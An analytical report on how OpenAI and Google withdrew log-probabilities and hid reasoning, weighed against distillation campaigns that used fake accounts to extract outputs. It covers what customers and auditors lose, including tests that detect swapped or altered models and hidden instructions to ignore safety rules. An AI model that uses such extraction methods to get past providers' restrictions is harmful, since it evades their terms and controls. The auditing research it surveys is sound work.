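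But the number of exchanges is poor evidence of how much a company gained. A company might use a million exchanges to collect solutions to problems its own model can't solve, or to turn a million web pages into tidy questions and answers. The second job needs a competent model, but it transfers little of what makes Claude or GPT special. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that most distillation is this fairly harmless processing of existing data, but that the benefits are very uneven and can be massive for a skill that a laboratory has not yet built its own system to train. That would fit MiniMax's concentration on agents and coding, but not the claim that a whole model depends on copied data.

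Anthropic and OpenAI also have a stake in whether their accusations are believed, because they compete with the companies they name and support tighter export controls. Anthropic argues that people who don't know about these campaigns wrongly take Chinese progress as a sign that the controls don't work. This stake doesn't make Anthropic's traffic counts wrong. The company gives some grounds for its attributions, including technical records that matched staff profiles and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners, but outsiders can't check the records.

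The best corroboration comes from Chinese sources, which don't depend on the word of the injured companies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that Chinese organizations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. These documents are better evidence that the output was used than of what effect it had. News Made Clear's summary of the review, *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), describes both how common the practice is and its influence on the technology race as uncertain.

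China's commerce ministry rejected the agencies' accusations on September 9, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. It called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, and Chinese officials had reportedly made the same defense in talks with the United States in July. They are right about the technique, which is not in itself illegal and which Anthropic also calls legitimate. Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, though the developers of those models chose to publish the weights. Anthropic objects to the use of fake accounts and the violation of its terms, which the ministry's defense of the technique doesn't address.

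Contrary to the agencies' view, distillation was more plausibly one factor among several. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members have good reason to take the threat seriously, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developers can get and how much computing power they have to train it. A company with all 151 million exchanges would still need a strong base model and the chips to train it further.

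In June 2026, people also disputed whether anyone can distill a model through an API at all. Much of the disagreement depends on whether "distill" means only training on a teacher's scores or also includes training on its text. Anthropic and the agencies use the broader meaning. DeepSeek did too when it called its small versions of R1 distilled, since it trained them on text alone. The narrow definition is a good reason to doubt that the campaigns reproduced any model's exact behavior, but they could still have transferred skills.

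Only the accused companies could test this directly, by training the same model with and without the collected data. The new defenses may provide a rougher test. If distillation is the core of these companies' work and Anthropic's figure of 90% to 99% is accurate, their next models should fall noticeably further behind, unless they have found the same data elsewhere.

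## What providers return and what they have withdrawn

While AI companies were working to protect reasoning traces, OpenAI and Google stopped returning log-probabilities for their newest models. Neither company gave a reason in its public documentation. Much of what is known about the change comes from customers who posted on support forums about requests that had stopped working. Their tests are good evidence of what a service returned on a given day, but their guesses about motive are much weaker.

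### OpenAI: from 100 scores to none

OpenAI's GPT-3 service returned the top 100 log-probabilities in 2021. OpenAI had cut the limit to five by the time researchers tried steering GPT-3.5. It raised the limit to 20 around March 2024, when it stopped logit bias from affecting the returned scores. OpenAI still listed 20 as the maximum in its API reference in November 2026, but many of its models now return no scores.

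Reasoning models were the first to come without scores. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini said they had to stop requesting log-probabilities. Another user replied that no reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview, released in September 2024, and that a GPT-5 chat variant didn't return them either, even though it did not reason.

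OpenAI partly reversed this in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-5.1 introduced a setting that turns reasoning off. The entry doesn't mention log-probabilities, but customers found that GPT-5.1 returned them.

Support for log-probabilities varied across the next few models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one customer reported that GPT-5.2 had started returning a server error for a kind of request that had worked a few days earlier. Another customer compared GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of each token they wrote, but only GPT-5.1 also returned five alternatives for each token. The other three failed when the customer asked for two or more. Later in the thread, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

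These failures look more like a fault than a policy. The thread includes two explicit refusals that OpenAI's API can send, one for reasoning models and one for customers who lack permission. The customers whose requests failed instead got a general server error with advice to try again, and the problem went away for GPT-5.4.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log-probability settings from any request with reasoning switched on. OpenAI says customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as they could in the earlier GPT-5.6 models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return log-probabilities.

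OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 (Rojas, 2026). In *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI tells developers to omit log-probability settings for both models, so the restriction is not limited to the most expensive one. It also advises customers who had turned reasoning off to use the low setting instead. GPT-6 Sol, released on September 22, 2026, could run without reasoning, but GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later, could not.

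The OpenAI models that still return log-probabilities are mostly cheap or old. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's price. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which do not reason, will shut down on January 14, 2027. After that, customers who want log-probabilities from OpenAI will probably have to use a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. They would then get log-probabilities only for output produced without reasoning, the ability that copiers have lately wanted most.

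### Google: a launch, interruptions and a withdrawal

Google offers its Gemini models through the Gemini API and through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, and the two have not always returned the same numbers.

Early access was limited. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, one customer reached a daily cap on requests with log-probabilities after three calls. Another got an unsupported-feature error from four Gemini models.

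Google officially launched log-probabilities on Vertex AI on July 16, 2025. The announcement, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025), described how to get the score of each chosen token and of up to 20 alternatives. Its example used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google promoted the feature for tasks such as classification and autocomplete.

Around October 24, 2025, the Gemini API began rejecting requests for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 models. Customers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that the same code had worked the day before, and one looked for an announcement and found none. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned log-probabilities for one customer, and another got them from Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI. A third had been trying to use the feature for almost a year and called access very inconsistent.

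Vertex AI changed next, by late April 2026. A customer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had stopped returning scores on the day of the report. Another customer confirmed this, then found that Gemini 2.5 had stopped too, and guessed that Google might be moving the Gemini 3 models from preview to full release.

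The interruption to Gemini 2.5 ended for at least one customer. In August 2026, J_Kvt wrote in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash worked perfectly, but the two newer models returned no log-probabilities on either service. J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug or a deliberate decision, and whether the feature would come back. Someone, apparently on Google's staff, replied, "WAI [working as intended], logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

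If the reply did come from Google, the company left the scores out on purpose. The words "no longer" also match the earlier reports that Gemini 3 previews had returned them. But the reply didn't include a reason or any indication of whether the feature would come back.

Some other gaps in Google's support may be simple omissions. A customer reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that a newer Google interface had no log-probability fields, although the older one did. Google also accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but when Jiri_Podivin asked in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* about getting log-probabilities this way, the reply was that the format did not support them yet.

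### The position in late 2026

| Models | Log-probabilities | Logit bias | Embeddings | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | None | Unclear | From separate OpenAI models | Hidden, with summaries |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off; the API's limit is 20 | Unclear | From separate OpenAI models | Hidden, with summaries |
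| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | Unclear | Unclear | Hidden, with summaries on request |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 on Vertex AI | Unclear | Unclear | Hidden, with summaries on request |
| Claude models before Fable 5.2 | None | None as of March 2024 | Unclear | Summaries |
| Open-weight models on the customer's own computers, such as DeepSeek's R1 | All | Any | Internal vectors are readable | Complete |

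What Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2, xAI's Grok models and DeepSeek's own paid service return is not established here.

Support for logit bias can vary across OpenAI's models, and it is unclear which ones accept it. The guides for GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 don't list it among the settings that developers must remove, but they don't confirm that it works either.

GPT-6 Astra produces no embeddings, and customers can't fine-tune it through OpenAI's service, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Outsiders therefore have neither ordinary fine-tuning nor the scores that some substitutes need to adapt OpenAI's most expensive GPT-6 model. They can still search for a better prompt or train another model on its text.

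Customers get some information about hidden reasoning. According to Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, each response includes the number of reasoning tokens. In one of its examples, GPT-5 produced 2,919 tokens, of which 1,792 were hidden reasoning, so the customer could read only about 39% of the output. Microsoft offers summaries of the reasoning but does not guarantee one for every request. It warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning in any other way may violate its acceptable use policy and lead to suspension. Gemini returns only the final output by default, but customers can switch on summaries, according to Google's *Gemini が考えています*.

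Since June 4, 2026, OpenAI has also let customers request moderation scores in the same response as the generated text. A separate model produces these scores by rating the prompt and the reply for several kinds of harmful content. An outsider could use them to choose the least harmful of several replies, much as researchers have used Perspective API's toxicity scores. But the scores are for finished text and don't show which other tokens the model might have produced.

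### Possible reasons for the withdrawal

The obvious suspicion is that OpenAI withholds log-probabilities from some models for security reasons. Google and OpenAI had already restricted their APIs over the leak of early 2024, and Google had restricted its fine-tuning service over training losses in 2025. OpenAI also says it hides reasoning to prevent copying. The models without log-probabilities include OpenAI's most capable ones, which is consistent with a concern about copying.

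But several of the companies' other decisions fit this explanation badly. OpenAI raised its limit from five to 20 scores in the same month that it closed the 2024 leak. Google launched log-probabilities on Vertex AI more than a year after that leak became public. And OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, which can return scores, in the same month that it published its account of a campaign to extract reasoning from its models.

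OpenAI's rule also prevents customers of the GPT-6 models from setting temperature and a related sampling parameter when reasoning is on. Neither setting returns a number, although temperature affects how much an outsider can learn from sampled text. This suggests that OpenAI decided to take control of sampling away from customers generally while a model reasons, and that withholding log-probabilities is only one part of that decision.

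There is a good technical reason to treat scores differently once a model reasons, because the score of the final answer no longer measures how likely the model was to give that answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question after writing a reasoning trace r. The overall probability of "yes" is

P(yes) = Σᵣ P(r) × P(yes | r)

where the sum covers every trace the model might have written. Say that 60% of the traces lead to "yes" and 40% to "no", and that after each trace the model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "yes" is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But the API would return only the score that follows the one trace the model wrote, which is 0.99 for whichever answer it reached. A customer might read this as near certainty, although asking again would give the opposite answer about four times in ten.

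Repeated sampling would reveal the 0.60 from text alone. The returned score still shows whether the model was still uncertain after finishing its reasoning, but it is easy to misread, and a provider might prefer not to return it. Scores for the likely tokens at each position in the reasoning would largely reveal the trace that the provider is hiding.

This explanation fits OpenAI's rule well, because GPT-6 Luna can return scores only with reasoning off. It fits Google's record less well. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, but it still returned log-probabilities on Vertex AI. The Gemini 3 previews also returned them until Google disabled the feature. Google could evidently return scores from reasoning models, so it must have stopped for some other reason or changed its mind about whether the scores were useful.

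Providers may also have restricted log-probabilities because of the work needed to serve them. A model computes all its logits anyway, so the extra work is mostly in sorting, formatting and sending them. For a 500-token answer with 20 alternatives per token, OpenAI's format requires 10,000 entries, each with the token, its bytes and its log-probability. At roughly 60 characters per entry, that is 600,000 characters of scores for an answer of about 2,000 characters. A company can handle this volume, but it also has to build and test the feature for every new model and interface. The server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 suggest that this work sometimes went wrong. Google's early daily cap may have been meant to save capacity, though it would also have slowed anyone collecting scores in bulk.

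One participant in the GPT-5 thread theorized that OpenAI had been calculating altered log-probabilities to hide information about special tokens and unlikely choices, and had probably dropped the feature for that reason. OpenAI documents only the placeholder for tokens outside the top 20, and the participant gave no evidence for the rest of the theory.

The best-supported explanation for OpenAI withholding scores is that it considers them unsuitable while a model reasons. Protection against copying may be a further benefit. The evidence doesn't favor any one explanation for Google. If either company wanted to prevent copying, the distillation experiments suggest that withholding scores does little.

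### What open-weight models make available

Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public and read every score it computes. DeepSeek has published the weights of V3 and R1, so what its paid service returns matters much less than what OpenAI's service returns for its closed models. xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models, and OpenAI has published those of its GPT-oss models.

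The standard software for running such models does not always return every score by default. In *Add scores output from TGI*, a user asking about Hugging Face's server software learned that it can return log-probabilities for the tokens a model writes and, with another setting, for the tokens in the prompt. It does not normally return the full logits at each step. Whoever runs the model can change the software or use a different program, but a customer of a closed service has to accept the provider's limit.

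Scores for the prompt are especially useful because they let a user rate a complete known answer in one request, as Zhao and colleagues' prompt search required. Users of open models can also compute exact gradients or fine-tune the weights directly, so they have little need for the substitutes that outsiders use on closed models.

Withholding scores therefore can't stop anyone from using these methods. It can protect only what a particular closed model does better than the open ones. Suppose a closed model solves 80 tasks and an open model solves 70 of them. For those 70, an outsider can get scores, reasoning and weights from the open model. Withholding the closed model's scores matters only for the other ten, and the provider still sells the answers to those as text.

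## What customers and auditors lose when scores are withheld

Withholding scores also affects customers who don't want to copy or adapt a model. Some use log-probabilities to decide how much to trust an answer. Outside auditors use them to check whether a service still runs the model it advertises. Both groups can instead use methods that need only text, but these vary widely in cost and quality.

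### Confidence in a label

Log-probabilities are easiest to use when the answer is a single label. In Dong's demonstration for Google, the model labels a lukewarm restaurant review "neutral" with a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 0.98. A company could automatically accept every label with a probability above 0.90 and send the rest to a person. It could also flag reviews whose two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities.

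Without scores, a customer can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared these methods on four classification tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a correct label got higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

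| Source of the confidence estimate | Ranking score | Cost relative to the label alone |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the label | 0.623 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence in the two best guesses | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Agreement among four samples | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence, adjusted with log-probabilities | 0.670 | 1.7 |

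None of these methods ranks answers well, and the plain log-probability did worse than asking the model. On this evidence, a customer who loses log-probabilities can get an equally good ranking for about twice the price.

The bigger loss is in precision. On film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews. A customer who wanted at least 98% accuracy on the accepted labels had to reject 39.7% of the reviews, because the next lower confidence threshold gave slightly less than 98%. The method in the last row averages over the digits the model might have written when stating its confidence, which produces hundreds of different values and reduces the rejected share to 28.1%. For 10,000 reviews, people would have 1,160 fewer to read.

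How log-probabilities compare with stated confidence also depends on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The answer's probability had an average ranking score of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702. A commercial API returns scores for the answer the model has just written, so its customers are in the more favorable position.

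Customers still should not treat the probability as the chance that an answer is correct. In that position, the models' average confidence was higher than their accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Far more than one in ten of the answers that pass a threshold of 0.90 may therefore be wrong, so a customer has to check the threshold against examples with known answers.

### What repeated sampling costs

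Research on sampling seems to conflict. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that agreement among samples is often better calibrated than stated confidence, but Merdjanovska and colleagues ranked agreement last of five methods. They used only four samples, so with two possible labels the winner could get only two, three or four votes. Those three levels of confidence are too few for a useful threshold. The ranking also depended on how they handled the gaps between levels. Agreement came first under one common calculation but last under the one they recommend.

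More samples give finer confidence levels, but the price rises in proportion and is highest for models that reason before answering. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used four runs per question for most tests and 32 for a competition mathematics test. If each run takes 10,000 tokens, a confidence estimate from 32 runs takes 320,000 tokens.

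For reasoning models, however, log-probabilities would not make sampling unnecessary, because the score of a final answer reflects only one reasoning trace.

### Checking answers against documents

Many companies have a model answer questions from documents that a search system retrieves. Dong suggests measuring how well the documents support an answer by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. In a test with a made-up knowledge base, the average was highest when the search had found the right document.

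This was a product demonstration without accuracy figures, so it is weak evidence. The average also falls when an answer uses unusual wording, and a model can assign a very high probability to a false statement it copies from a document. The score might help users spot a failed search with little extra work, but it can't establish that an answer is true.

A more direct check is to ask a model whether an answer is correct and read the probability of "yes". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) used this as a baseline for grading mathematics answers with three open models. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities were within 0.02 of zero or one, so most of them added little information to a plain yes or no.

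Missing scores can also restrict research. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) studied whether AI agents base their actions on information they should not rely on. Its main method measures how the probability of an action changes when the researchers remove that information. Closed models do not score text that a customer supplies, so the study used a weaker yes-or-no version instead. Only GPT-4o, which OpenAI is about to shut down, and GPT-4o mini returned usable scores for that version.

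### Detecting a changed model

A provider can change a model without telling its customers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a company can save money by serving a smaller model than it advertises or by storing the model's weights at lower precision. Changes can also be accidental. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone identified them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point.

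Log-probabilities are very sensitive to changes in a model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a model the same one-letter prompt repeatedly and compared the average log-probabilities of its first output token over time. These vary slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers used a statistical test to separate real changes from noise. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each is one model served by one provider) for more than four months. On 14 endpoints from the hosting company Fireworks, they found nine likely changes, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year.

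The researchers estimated that hourly monitoring with log-probabilities costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two text-based tests. Within months, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper text-based test. It monitors prompts for which a model gives two first tokens almost equal probability, so a tiny change in the weights can change the model's output. This test costs $2.20 a year and is nearly as accurate as the one that uses log-probabilities.

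These figures overstate the price difference. At the assumed prices, $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour, but the log-probability test compared ten responses from before a possible change with ten from after it. Sending ten requests an hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

The text-based test doesn't work everywhere. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. On two others the test failed because the service hid the model's reasoning, so they could not see its first token. The test also requires setting the temperature, which OpenAI does not allow while its GPT-6 models reason. The most expensive closed models, which return no log-probabilities, are therefore also the hardest to monitor through text.

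### Comparing a service with a genuine copy

An auditor who has the advertised model's weights can check a service without any scores from it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, measured how typical the service's answers would be for the genuine model. For each prompt, they took one answer from the service and 100 from their copy of the model. They then used the copy to score each answer by how high its tokens ranked among the copy's predictions for the next token.

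If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of the 100. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should then fall in the lowest tenth. If 30 do, the service is probably running something else.

When the researchers added hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, the test detected them in 86% to 90% of trials, averaged over shares of altered replies from none to all. It detected models stored at 4-bit precision in 39% to 64% of trials, and those at 8-bit precision in only 5% to 13%. A mild reduction in precision seems to leave little trace in text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of 8-bit models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

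When Zhu and colleagues tested live services, they found clear differences at two companies hosting Llama 3.2 3B. The test raised an alarm in 96% of trials at one company and 99% at the other, but in only 9% when they ran the genuine model on a different type of chip. An alarm does not prove deception, since a different software setting can also change the output.

Auditors can't use this test on closed models because they have no genuine copy to compare them with. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) audits a service from repeated text replies and uses the service's log-probabilities only as an extra check, but it has a similar limit because it needs probabilities from a trusted reference model.

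### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 0.8. An auditor normally needs the probabilities to measure calibration. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, showed that the auditor only needs to learn, once per question, whether the hidden probability is above a chosen threshold.

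Suppose an auditor has two similar groups of 1,000 statements and never learns the exact probability the model gives any of them. In the first group, the model gives 300 statements at least a 0.8 probability of being true, and 270 of them are true. In the second, it gives 200 statements at least a 0.9 probability, and 190 are true. So in a typical group, about 100 statements fall between the two thresholds, and about 80 of those are true. The model's average confidence for those statements is about 0.85, so it is overconfident by about five percentage points.

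The team tested the method on four open models with yes-or-no questions. With one query per question, the method measured calibration much more accurately than the models' stated confidence did. Matching that accuracy by reconstructing each probability took four or five queries per question. The team also used the results to correct the models' overconfidence, and got more than 98% of the improvement that visible probabilities would have allowed.

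But an auditor needs more questions when each one yields less information. By the team's error bounds, reducing the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as many questions with visible probabilities and about 316 times as many with threshold results. The method also depends on logit bias. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have withdrawn that setting, though OpenAI still offers it on some models. If a provider removes both scores and logit bias, auditors are left with the model's stated confidence and repeated sampling.

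### Trust and copying

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should see this openness as a feature, because customers who can detect changes have more reason to trust a provider, and a provider can use its model's characteristic scores to prove which model is its own. Complete scores can also show what kind of change the provider made. If the scores shift but keep the same underlying structure, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the structure changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. The same comparison could expose a company that sells someone else's open model under its own name in breach of the license.

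They concede that complete scores also make it cheaper to copy a model or recover its hidden prompts, but reply that both threats were already known. That reply is incomplete, because a known threat becomes more serious when it costs less to carry out. A better reply is that student models in the distillation experiments learned most of a skill from written solutions alone.

The case for trust also has a weakness, because providers have less reason to cooperate the more they have to hide. Cai and colleagues list limiting the returned information as one way a dishonest provider could avoid detection. Outsiders cannot tell whether a provider that does this is dishonest or is honestly protecting its model.

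### Partial access

Rounding would do ordinary customers little harm. Rounded to two decimals, the probabilities in Dong's example are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.00, which is still precise enough to apply a 0.90 threshold. But rounding could make small changes in a model harder to detect, and it doesn't prevent copying, since AutoTrust trained its two models on Jev's rounded probabilities.

A shorter list of scores also preserves the simplest uses. When *Auditing the Judge* limited its grading test to the top 20 log-probabilities, the ranking score changed by less than 0.0001, because "yes" and "no" were almost always on the list. Measuring confidence in a single label requires only the score of the token the model wrote, which is all that most commercial providers now return, according to Ellis and colleagues. Zhao and Zhu's worst-case analysis suggests that even this score could help someone copy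 the model.

Rate limits would hardly affect auditors, since an auditor who sends ten one-token requests an hour uses only 87,600 scored tokens a year. But copiers can evade such limits with multiple accounts, and no limit can separate copiers from large customers. A company that classifies a million reviews needs a million scored tokens, the same number a copier would get from 2,000 written solutions of 500 tokens each.

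Providers could instead give vetted researchers fuller access. OpenAI set a small precedent when it let Carlini and colleagues test its models and then confirmed their measurements. Such access could include scores for text that researchers supply, which the study of agents' actions lacked. It would suit research on calibration, but it would be a poor way to catch a provider that secretly swaps models, because the provider could serve the genuine model to researchers and a cheaper one to everyone else. To detect swaps, Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that could prove which model produced a reply without revealing any scores, though this would work only if providers agreed to install it.
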